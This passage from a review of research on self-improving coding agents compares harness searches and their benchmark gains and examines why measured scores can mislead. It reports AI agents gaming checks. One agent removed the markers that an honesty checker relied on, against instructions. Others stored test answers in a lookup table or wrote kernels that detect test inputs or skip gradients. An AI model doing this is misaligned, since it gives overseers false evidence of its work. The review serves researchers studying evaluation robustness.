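| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
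| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The paper concludes that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but on Polyglot both Claude models solved only about three more of the 225 tasks. The harness evolved on Polyglot seems to have compensated mainly for weaknesses of o3-mini.

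The agents also did better on the benchmark they had not seen during the search. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised o3-mini's score on Polyglot from 14.2% to 28.9%, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. When o1 suggested improvements during the search, it could see the benchmark's hidden tests, so an agent might have raised its score by writing answers into its own code. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this when they inspected the edits, and SWE-bench answers would not have helped on Polyglot.

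### How an agent defeated a check on its own honesty

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call and its result as ordinary text. For example, it might write that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect invented tool results, the harness added markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. These markers stayed visible in the conversation, and the model tended to copy them when it invented a result, so a checking program searched the model's own text for them. An agent earned up to 1 point per task for avoiding invented results, and up to 2 if it also used tools properly throughout.

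One line of agents reached a perfect score of 2 after two edits by removing the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model kept inventing results, but the checking program found nothing because there were no markers for the model to copy. Another agent in the same run reached 1.67 without cheating, partly by removing text about tools that had never run.

The agents could not see or edit the checking program, but they could edit the harness that supplied its evidence, and that was enough to defeat it. Zhang and colleagues caught this case because they had kept a record of every edit and read the one behind the perfect score. Agents cheated more often when they could see the checking program. A developer who lets an agent rewrite its harness therefore has to protect the checking program and also record tool use outside the harness.

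### Improvement without repeated benchmark runs

An agent might save money by judging changes to itself from the code alone instead of testing every version. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ELITE that takes this approach. In each generation, the agent reads its own code, lists several specific weaknesses and fixes each one in a separate copy of itself. Simple scripts then discard copies that do not run or that lack a required function. The agent compares the code of the remaining copies, decides which changes are compatible, and combines those in a single new version. This version replaces the old one if it passes stricter checks, such as whether tool calls work.

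None of this involves attempting a benchmark task. Ren and colleagues tested the result afterwards on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro:

| System | Score | Search time relative to ELITE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | – |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 1 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 8.8 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, which favours agents with successful descendants | 88.3% | 3.2 |

With only 60 tasks, the gap between ELITE and the best system is less than two tasks. However, ELITE's performance collapsed without the simple checks.

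This is surprising because a model's assessment of its own work is usually the weakest signal for self-improvement. The method may have worked because the model had already learned from public code what a good coding agent looks like, so it could identify a missing feature without measuring its effect. If so, the method should work less well for a harness in a field with few public examples. ELITE's approach gives an agent no benchmark score to exploit during the search, but people learn only at the end whether the changes helped.

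### Would a better harness or a newer model do as well?

The gains look less impressive if the agents are only catching up with what engineers have already built. The Darwin Gödel Machine started without features that good coding agents already had, such as precise editing, and most of its progress may have come from adding them. On SWE-bench, its best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, but did worse than the leading closed agents. On Polyglot, however, it did better than Aider, a coding agent that people had developed against that benchmark for a year.

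A newer model might also make the harness matter less. On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting harness raised the score from 14.2% to 32.0%. That is more than the whole search achieved with o3-mini, and the evolved harness added almost nothing to the better model's score. On SWE-bench, however, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.7 in the starting harness did not help, while the evolved harness tripled the newer model's score. SWE-bench tasks often require changes to several files in a large project, which even a strong model has trouble making if its only editing tool overwrites whole files, whereas in Polyglot the agent usually writes one file from scratch.

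Experiments with later models show that harness edits can still help. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that bases its edits on comparisons, such as between an agent that failed a task and one that solved it. It raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same harness scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but that score alone is weak evidence of the harness's effect, because a stronger model may also do well in a simple harness.

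Darzi and colleagues found much smaller gains in a stricter test. They split each benchmark so that the final score came only from tasks not used in the search, and repeated each search twelve times. Their starting harness was a prompt and a loop that writes a solution, runs the tests and tries once more.

| Model | Benchmark | Starting harness | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Polyglot | 22.0% | 28.4% |
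| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot | 57.4% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained slightly more from harness edits than the older GPT-4o on Polyglot and slightly less on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems. This is evidence against the idea that stronger models make harness edits pointless. The difference between these results and Liu and colleagues' 42-point gain could come from the models, the starting harnesses or the size of the search, among other things. Liu and colleagues' score also covers the whole of Polyglot, which probably includes tasks that guided their search.

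Live-SWE-agent, which is included in the survey by Ren and colleagues, suggests that strong models can instead write the tools they need while working on a problem. The agent starts with little more than a command line. This gives a developer less reason to pay for a long search beforehand, but if the agent discards its tools afterwards, it has to build similar ones again next time.

Zhang and colleagues accept that newer models have allowed simpler harnesses on current coding benchmarks. But they argue that some parts of a harness can never move into the model, including external memory, advanced tools and separate checks on the model's work. Even a very capable model with fixed weights cannot remember last week's tasks unless something outside it stores them. Better models may therefore need fewer instructions and workarounds but still need these other parts.

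An agent that builds a harness no better than a good human-written one can still save engineers time, particularly if they would otherwise have to adjust the harness for every new model. Whether this is worth $22,000 depends on how long the harness stays useful, and the Polyglot results show that a change of model can remove most of the benefit. A cheaper method such as ELITE would make it practical to repeat the search with each model release. To decide whether to keep the new harness, a developer would have to compare it with the best existing one, using the newest model and tasks that the agent had never used.

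## Does a self-improved agent become better at improving itself?

The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine solved far more programming tasks than the initial agent, but that alone does not mean it had become better at rewriting agents. The two skills probably overlap in programming, because rewriting an agent is itself a programming task, and *Darwin Gödel Machine* relies on that overlap. The link is weaker in other domains. Learning to write better poems, for example, does not teach an agent to edit its own code.

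A rising score cannot settle the matter either. An agent that has become a better improver may still progress more slowly, because it made the easy changes first. The opposite can also happen, as a simplified model by Liu and colleagues implies. In this model a harness has L features, d of them are faulty, and each task needs k features to work at once. The agent then solves a share of the tasks equal to

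((L − d)/L)ᵏ.

Suppose there are 100 features and each task needs five of them. Repairing ten features raises the score from 3% to 8% if 50 were faulty, and from 59% to 100% if only ten were. The later repairs add far more to the score, even if the agent has become no better at finding faults.

A swap test avoids both problems by giving the old and new agents the same starting code and the same budget. Both agents then face equally difficult work, and neither can win just by making more attempts.

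### How AIDE² works

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system that rewrites a research agent, and test one of the resulting agents in this way. AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a measurable goal. It edits the code, sees a public score after each attempt, and stops when it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers the language model's fees and the cost of running the code. It then chooses one version to submit.

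The outer loop works on the research agent itself:

1. An outer agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best one so far.
2. The rewritten agent works through a fixed set of tasks, with the same budget for each task as every other candidate.
3. The system scores the submitted solutions on private data that the research agent never sees. The average of these scores is the agent's grade.
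4. If the grade is the highest so far, the rewritten agent becomes the one that the next step edits.

In symbols, the grade of agent a is

g(a) = (1/T) × Σ rₜ(x̂ₜ),

where T is the number of tasks, x̂ₜ is the solution that the agent submits for task t, and rₜ is its private score. To reduce the effect of luck, the system runs each task several times. The fixed budget means that an agent has to earn a better grade by using its money well, since it cannot spend more.

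The tasks involve training models, solving optimisation puzzles from programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other agents. The language models stay the same throughout. Gemini 3 Flash runs every research agent, and the more capable Claude Opus 4.7 runs the outer agent. The more expensive model adds relatively little to the total cost, because proposing a rewrite costs much less than grading it.

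The first research agent, AIDE₀, is a pared-down version of AIDE, the tree-search harness from the early days of MLE-bench. The outer agent is a related but more polished agent that Weco AI developed over two years and uses in production. It stayed in the outer loop throughout the main run, so the rewritten agents never did any rewriting themselves. The main run therefore tests whether AIDE² can produce better research agents, not whether those agents are better at improving agents.

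### What the seven rewrites achieved

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-built agent on the same tasks. The first two accepted rewrites came within six steps, and the other five took another 79 steps. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

Private grading mattered, because about a quarter of the graded rewrites that failed to beat the best agent had beaten it on the public scores. Some of the failed rewrites were based on reasonable ideas, such as AlphaEvolve's separate "island" populations, which lowered the grade by 0.021 here.

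The final agent, AIDE₈₅ (the number is the step that produced it), differs from AIDE₀ in three main ways:

- **Search.** AIDE₀ always builds on the solution with the best score. AIDE₈₅ divides its attempts among five broad strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and favours those that have done well or had few tries. Every five steps it also takes the best solution so far and continues it under a different strategy.
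- **Memory.** AIDE₀ puts the full history of its attempts into most prompts, which grow until they sometimes exceed what the model can read. AIDE₈₅ uses a short summary instead, and adds recent error messages only if at least 15% of attempts have crashed. On two of the outside benchmarks, its prompts ended up about 50 times shorter.
- **Robustness.** AIDE₈₅ reminds the model that private data will decide the score, and asks again if the model returns almost no code.

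Some of the new code did nothing useful. For example, one rule penalises solutions whose high scores might be due to luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on later runs, it never changed which solution the agent submitted. They also describe the finished agents as complex and hard to interpret, which would make them harder to maintain in a product.

Another change affected the grading. The private scoring script for one task failed on every test case if a single case failed, and AIDE₈₅ contains a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But if a rewrite can change how scoring works, part of the rise in the grade may not reflect better research.

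The outside benchmarks are therefore a better guide, since they were not used to choose the agents. ALE-Bench consists of long optimisation problems from programming contests, and FML-bench consists of research tasks. The MLE-bench score is the average percentile on 22 of that benchmark's contests. In the WeatherBench 2 task, which is unlike anything in the search, the agent improves the core of a physics-based weather model.

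| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-bench | FML-bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1,536 | 67.8 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1,713 | 73.0 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1,790 | 72.2 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 | 70.8 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

AIDE₈₅ beat AIDE₀ on all four tests, but its advantage over the human-built agent was less consistent. The gap between those two is much smaller than the uncertainty on FML-bench, and they are close on MLE-bench. The gap is large on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent did no better than AIDE₀ there, so it was a weak comparison. On the weather task, both rewritten agents found nearly the same solution in all three runs, while the human-built agent came close to it in at most one. The last two rewrites, at steps 63 and 85, clearly helped only on ALE-Bench.

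The agents also became less prone to reward hacking, although the grade did not directly reward this. Srikanth and colleagues had them write kernels, a task not included in the search, then placed the kernels in real training runs. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster when timed alone but, in training, kept less than half of that speedup or crashed. The rate fell from 55% for AIDE₀ to 32% for AIDE₈₅, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. These rates correspond to 21, 12 and 15 of the 38 combinations of kernel and training run. A kernel can also fail in training without exploiting the timing test, so some of the fall may reflect more reliable code.

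All five authors work for Weco AI, which has an interest in the result. Two of them, Zhengyao Jiang and Yuxiang Wu, are its chief executive and chief technology officer. The company offers a commercial platform for this kind of automated experiment, according to Jiang in *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*. The human-built agent is also Weco's. To show that it is a strong baseline, Srikanth and colleagues compared it with six others on FML-bench, where it came first by a small margin, but they left out the agent that the benchmark's creators had introduced.

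### The ignition test

For the loop to accelerate, a rewritten agent would have to be better at rewriting agents than the one that produced it. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this with what they call the ignition test. In one set of runs, they put AIDE₄₇, the best agent after the first 50 steps, in the outer loop. In a second set, the human-built agent stayed in the outer loop. Both agents started by editing AIDE₄₇, and each completed three runs of 50 steps.

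The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as the improver and 0.782 with the human-built agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the human-built agent needed about 40, so AIDE₄₇ might be the more efficient improver. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the three runs in each set varied too much, and they claim only that AIDE₄₇ was not obviously worse.

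The result of such a test depends partly on luck, because the inner search can go well or badly and the grades are noisy. Suppose, for illustration, that final grades have a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs and that one agent is really better by 0.005. With three runs per agent, the standard error of the comparison would be 0.008, which is larger than the difference. Researchers would need about 32 runs per agent for the difference to be twice the standard error. The six runs in the ignition test already took 300 steps, three times as many as the main run.

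The test also doesn't show whether AIDE₄₇ is a better improver than AIDE₀, the much simpler agent it descends from, because AIDE₀ was never run in the outer loop. The test compared AIDE₄₇ with the human-built agent that produced it, which is the right comparison for deciding which of the two should run the next round. But AIDE₄₇ could be a far better improver than AIDE₀ and still only draw with the human-built agent, which took two years of human work.

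### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people designed the step that analyses failures and requests an improvement, and no agent could change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which carries out tasks, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The archive works as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the main experiments, people set the rule for choosing parents, the tests and the language models, and the hyperagents could not change them.

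The table shows the results in four areas. In the first three, the searches started with a very simple agent. The mathematics search started with a human-designed grader and a meta agent from earlier searches.

| Task | Start | After the search | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming exercises (Polyglot) | 8.4% | 26.7% | Darwin Gödel Machine: 30.7% |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0% | 71.0% | Existing reviewer agent: 63.0% |
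| Writing a reward that trains a four-legged robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | Standard reward: 0.348 |
| Grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems | 56.1% | 60.1% | The human-designed grader was the start |

The rise from 0% to 71% on paper review exaggerates the progress. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, whereas random guessing would be right half the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning the format.

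The unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine typically scored zero on both paper review and robot reward design. When people adapted its fixed instructions to these tasks, it scored 59.0% on paper review and 0.348 on reward design, and the hyperagents' lead over this version was not statistically significant. The main benefit of letting agents edit their own improvement procedure was therefore that people didn't have to adapt it for each task.

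Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with the meta agent frozen in its original form. The typical result on paper review was still zero, and the robot score was 0.213. In the successful searches, the meta agents built themselves tools without being asked. One recorded scores across generations and calculated whether they were rising. Another kept written notes on what to try next. After one version started accepting 94% of papers, the meta agent used the notes to record the overcorrection and propose clearer grounds for rejection.

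### A test of transferred improvement skill

To find out whether the meta agents had learned anything general, Zhang and colleagues moved them to mathematics grading, which they had never worked on. Each meta agent had 50 attempts to produce a better task agent and could not change itself during the test. The measure, called imp@50, is the best new agent's test score minus the starting agent's. Five repeated runs gave these typical results:

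| Carried over from paper review and robotics | imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The first and third rows compare the old and new meta agents, which started from the same task agent and made the same number of attempts. Only the new one succeeded. This is the clearest evidence so far that an agent can become a better improver by editing itself, and that the skill can carry over to another subject. Agents from the human-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test.

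However, the old meta agent was a very weak baseline, and the starting task agent again scored zero because of its format. A meta agent that had learned to find and fix such faults would have a large advantage even before it improved the grading itself. The test also counts attempts but not their cost, and a meta agent that keeps long notes may cost more to run.

The advantage nearly disappeared in a longer search, when Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep editing themselves for 200 steps. Searches that began with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640, and searches that began with the original simple agent reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred skill seems to have saved time early on without clearly raising the final score. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

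The researchers also let the system change how it chooses parents. According to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, the rules the system found were better than choosing at random but not as good as those people had designed.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

A full swap test after every edit would be far too expensive. A cheaper clue is how well an agent's descendants do. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, use this clue to decide which agent should produce the next child. They call an agent together with all its descendants a clade, after the biologist Julian Huxley's term for a line of common descent. An agent's clade score is

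tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade.

Suppose agent A passes six of ten tests and its two children pass three and four. Agent B passes only four, but its children pass seven and eight. A search based on each agent's own score would continue from A. A's clade score is 13/30 (43%) and B's is 19/30 (63%), so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually continue from B.

The method draws a random number for each agent from a range of plausible success rates, then picks the agent with the highest number. The range is wide if the agent's clade has taken few tests, so an agent from a little-tested clade is sometimes picked over the one with the highest clade score.

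The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates creating agents from testing them. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine run a batch of tests on each new agent straight away, and finish the batch even if the agent fails nine in a row. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs tests one at a time, mostly on agents that are doing well. It creates a new agent only when Nᵅ is at least as large as the number of agents in the archive, where N is the number of tests so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, it needs to have run 100 tests in total before it can add an agent to an archive of ten.

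Wang and colleagues found that the scores used by the two earlier systems predicted long-term improvement poorly, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. The clade score's correlations were 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. In their SWE-bench comparison, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of the tasks, while the earlier systems reached 50.0% and 53.3%. It used less than half the computing time. The comparison had only 60 tasks, so the accuracy gaps are four and two tasks. The 50% reported in the original Darwin Gödel Machine paper cannot be fairly compared with these results because the two papers used different models, as Darzi and colleagues note.

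Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine changes its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. A theorem shows that the method could make the same decisions without proofs if it knew exactly how good the best agent in each clade would eventually become. In practice, it can only estimate this from the descendants that already exist. The theorem also assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every edit uses the same amount.

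The clade score also mixes improvement skill with inheritance. A child starts with its parent's code, so an agent that programs well tends to have children that program well, even if it is mediocre at editing agent code. A swap test avoids this by having both agents edit the same code. The clade score helps a search choose promising lineages, but a high score does not prove that an agent has become better at making improvements.

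### Why gains should level off

In all three systems the language models stay fixed, and there is a simple argument that this must eventually stop the gains. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, set it out. Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1, the system starts at V₀, and successive rounds add η₁, η₂ and so on. The total cannot exceed the room that is left:

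η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀.

A system that starts at 0.70 can therefore make at most 30 gains of 0.01, and if the rounds continue forever, the gains must shrink towards zero. If the system can reach only a fixed set of changes, the best of which gives quality B, then the room for improvement is B − V₀, which may be much smaller. A better improver would reach B sooner but could not exceed it. This would fit the hyperagents' results in mathematics, where transferred skill helped a lot over 50 attempts but hardly at all over 200 steps.

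*The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) argues that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish. The argument is sound, but it doesn't predict when this will happen. It also applies to any score with a maximum, so a flat curve does not show whether the model, the harness or the test has reached its limit. The Cambridge researchers and their collaborators say they have a method that avoids the ceiling set by a fixed test.

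When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had Claude models revise their attempts at 55 programming tasks over four rounds, the gain from each extra round shrank towards zero. In 401 real development sessions, the amount of code changed also declined from one commit (saved change) to the next. But 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools followed the same pattern, so the decline need not come from a limit on the model.

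Running more agents does not remove the ceiling. Picking the best of several answers can do no better than the best agent could, though it may reach that level sooner. A majority vote can do better if the agents fail on different tasks. In the same experiment, however, 30 agents from one model family tended to fail on the same tasks, and a majority failed on 23 of the 55.

### Can new tools raise the ceiling?

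The argument's weak point is its assumption that the set of possible changes is fixed. An agent that writes itself a new tool may be able to make changes it could not make before. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a script to run tests in isolation, then uses it in later rounds to check patches that it previously could not check. This expands the set of possible improvements without changing the model. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the harness to the workshop, where better tools let the hands do more but do not make them more skilful.

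On this view, the current harness sets a limit that the agent can raise by building tools. The model's weights set a higher limit that the agent cannot change. Progress could even speed up for a while as each tool makes the next one easier to build. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues openly assume, but do not prove, both the growth of the set and the final limit.

Some results suggest that harnesses often keep agents well below what their models can achieve. With a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench in the AIDE₈₅ harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in AIDE₀. On MLE-bench, however, AIDE₈₅ made almost no difference to Fable 5's performance. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite work by Xue and Yang, who let a model design its own improvement process as it worked. This approach beat more rigid methods with a strong model but lost to them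 with a medium one, as one would expect if the model limits what new tools can achieve.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* describes a related limit. If the models, data and feedback are fixed and a program can use them all, a single program could simulate the whole system, including every archived agent and every edit to the improver. Self-editing therefore cannot solve problems that no program with those resources could solve. This limit is very distant and leaves room for large gains in speed, cost and reliability.

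Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment, not yet run, that could show how much new tools matter. It would keep the model fixed, add abilities to the harness one at a time, and measure the gain from each round and the number of tasks the agent can solve given many tries. If new tools only help the agent find the same solutions sooner, the gain per round will rise but the number of solvable tasks will stay about the same. If they enlarge the set of possible changes, both should rise.

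Retraining can raise the higher ceiling because it changes the model itself. The same swap test would have the old and new models each direct the training of a successor, from the same starting point and with the same budget. Each run would include the cost of training a model. Even the ignition test, which trained no new language model to run its agents, was too expensive to repeat often enough for a clear answer.

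## How far can the measured gains be trusted?

Luck, overfitting and reward hacking can each raise an agent's score without any real improvement. An agent overfits when its work suits one test and little else, and it hacks the reward when it exploits a weakness in the evaluator. All three become more likely as an agent tries more versions, and some searches try thousands.

### The best of a hundred equal candidates

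Suppose an agent writes 100 versions of a training script, all equally good, with a true score of 70. Each test adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. About two thirds of the scores fall between 69 and 71, but the agent keeps only the highest. Each score has a 97.7% chance of being below 72, so the chance that all 100 are below it is 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. On average the highest score is 72.5, so the agent reports a gain of 2.5 points that comes entirely from random error.

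Scoring the winner again on data that played no part in the choice removes the overestimate. The expected score is then 70, because the new error is independent of the old one. This takes one extra test, for a total of 101. Testing every candidate four times and averaging the results takes 400 tests and only halves the error, so the winner still looks 1.25 points too good.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If true quality has a standard deviation of τ and the test error has a standard deviation of σ, the share of the lead that survives a fresh test is on average

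τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With τ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the share is 20%. The best of 100 candidates then appears to be 2.8 points above average but is really about 0.6 above.

Luck can also make an agent reject good changes. Once a lucky version sets the record at 72.5, a version whose true score is 71 will probably score lower and be rejected. Some of the rewrites that AIDE² rejected missed the record by only 0.004 to 0.007, a small gap compared with the variation between runs. Each rewrite that AIDE² accepts becomes the starting point for the next, and Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single false acceptance could derail the rest of the search.

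Google used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, gave AlphaEvolve an existing design to start from and a score that combined false alarms with missed attacks. They kept the training, validation and test prompts separate, and the test prompts also differed in kind from the others. One of AlphaEvolve's designs beat the baseline designs in more than 95% of bootstrap samples, which are drawn at random from the test results to check whether a win could be due to luck in the choice of test prompts.

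Kramár and colleagues also found that the same design produced better or worse probes depending on its random starting weights. Picking the probe that did best on the validation data improved results on the test data too, so the chosen probes really were better. This helps a company that wants one good probe, but we learn little from it about the design, because a design that gets 100 random starts will tend to beat an equally good design that gets ten. Repeated training runs helped the agents in InnovationEval in much the same way, and the agents barely mentioned this in their reports.

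### When a test stops representing the task

Programming contests offer a simple check for overfitting, because contestants see their scores on public test cases but are ranked on hidden ones. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took 30 searches in which agents had raised their public scores on such problems and scored the results on the hidden cases. They report that nine searches had improved on the hidden cases, nine had become worse and twelve had not changed. On one problem, the OpenEvolve system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden cases and another, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public ones.

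The problem tends to grow with the size of the program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small text parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, but the tests that combined those features were hidden. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden test scores varied widely, but its upper end (the 90th percentile) rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length.

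A database built by one agent passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join two tables or group rows, but it failed on queries that combined the two, because the grouping code could not find columns that came from the join. Zhao and colleagues call any such gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, although this agent had built what the visible tests required and had not cheated. The same could happen to an agent that edits its own harness and tests each new tool separately.

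### Exploiting the evaluator

Another agent in the same study had to write a C compiler. It used an existing compiler to work out the right output for every visible test, then stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program looked up each test and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search dropped the real compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

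Exploits are a greater danger than luck in a long search. In the table below, each version has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of containing an exploit, and the test error is again 1 point.

| Versions tried | How much luck flatters the best of equal versions | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 points | 10% |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 63% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | Over 99.9% |

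The effect of luck grows slowly as a search runs longer, but a long enough search will almost certainly find an exploit if one is possible to find. Because an exploit can score far above any legitimate version, the search will keep it.

The best-known example is the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of agents that wrote and improved kernels for NVIDIA chips. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced it in February 2025 and claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. Outsiders soon tested the published kernels and found that one with a claimed speedup of about 150 times was about three times slower than PyTorch. The evaluation was at fault because it could leave the reference version's correct answer in the chip's memory, which let a new kernel return that answer without doing the calculation. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a way to cheat, tightened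 the evaluation and said that it would revise its paper.

Newer models still exploit gaps in the tests. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test contains no negative numbers, so the correct output is the same as the input. The kernel checked whether the input had the test's shape and, if so, returned it unchanged. It passed with a recorded speedup of 374 times.

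Zhang and colleagues retested kernels from seven models on larger, smaller and negative inputs. They also turned on a setting, used by many engineers, that lets PyTorch use the chip's fast matrix units. GPT-5.5 was the best of the seven, but its average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. Running PyTorch without this realistic setting had raised the original figure more than the exploits had. For chains of several operations, the setting alone cut the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra inputs lowered it only to 0.85.

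Agents may still be able to write fast kernels despite these results. The models wrote five versions for each problem without any feedback, whereas systems such as MaxKernel test and revise their work. An engineer would also use only the faster kernels, and GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 52% of the single operations. But 28% of its correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch, which a speed test does not measure.

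### Faster kernels in real training runs

A kernel can be correct and fast in a test and still be useless for training. An appendix to *SpecBench* reports an experiment with 43 kernel tasks and three models from late 2025. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. Zhao and colleagues then used the finished kernels to train complete models. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel was faster in the isolated test, but training failed or did not speed up.

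Some agents had switched off the calculation of gradients, which training needs. Others had written kernels that worked only for the input sizes in the test, or had changed the numerical precision of the whole program. The share of tasks with an isolated speedup exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps of searching, and by 57.8 points after 100. Most of the real gains seem to come early, after which the search increasingly finds changes that help only in the test.

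The 73.8% probably overstates the amount of hacking, because the study counted a kernel as a failure if training was not measurably faster. If an operation takes up 1% of a training run and an agent makes it 1.2 times as fast, then by Amdahl's law the run becomes only 0.17% shorter, which ordinary variation in timing could easily hide. Srikanth and colleagues found rates of 32% to 55% for the agents in the AIDE² study, using a stricter definition of hacking and only 20 steps per search. Still, a kernel that saves nothing is no use to a company that wants cheaper training, whether or not hacking was involved.

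### What evolutionary coding agents change

Even when a gain is real, its source may be simpler than readers would guess from the final score. Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 searches by four AlphaEvolve-style systems, which evolve code. Each search ran for 100 rounds on a task from mathematics or programming contests. A language model labelled every edit with one or more of nine types, and its labels exactly matched a person's on 74.5% of a sample of 200.

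The most common type of edit was hyperparameter tuning, in which the agent changes a number but not the method. Other, less common edits were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.6 times as high for edits that added or removed an outside software library, and about 1.6 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm or made the code more efficient.

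The searches also repeated themselves. About 30% of the lines that agents added were ones they had deleted earlier. In one search, an agent changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value a few rounds later, deleted it again and then restored it again. (The paper describes the 30% as exact copies, but one of its appendices suggests that the figure includes lines in which only a number or a comment had changed.)

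To find out how much of the progress came from tuning, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the mathematics searches and used Bayesian optimisation to adjust the numbers in them. After only 24 trials each, 13 of 15 programs matched or beat the best score from the whole search. In one case the complete search had reached a score of 0.521, and tuning an intermediate program produced 0.886. The gains in these searches were real, but Bayesian optimisation could have done much of the later work with less compute. This agrees with the nanochat experiments, where a combination of a language model and a classical tuner did best.

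To test whether the breakthroughs were repeatable, they also ran the prompts behind 36 of them ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. Breakthroughs therefore depend partly on luck and partly on what the search had already found.

### What each safeguard catches

Developers have five main defences against misleading scores, and each has a gap that another can partly cover.

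| Safeguard | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Memorised answers, overfitting and, on first use, luck | Requirements that no test covers | Fresh data for each new round of choices |
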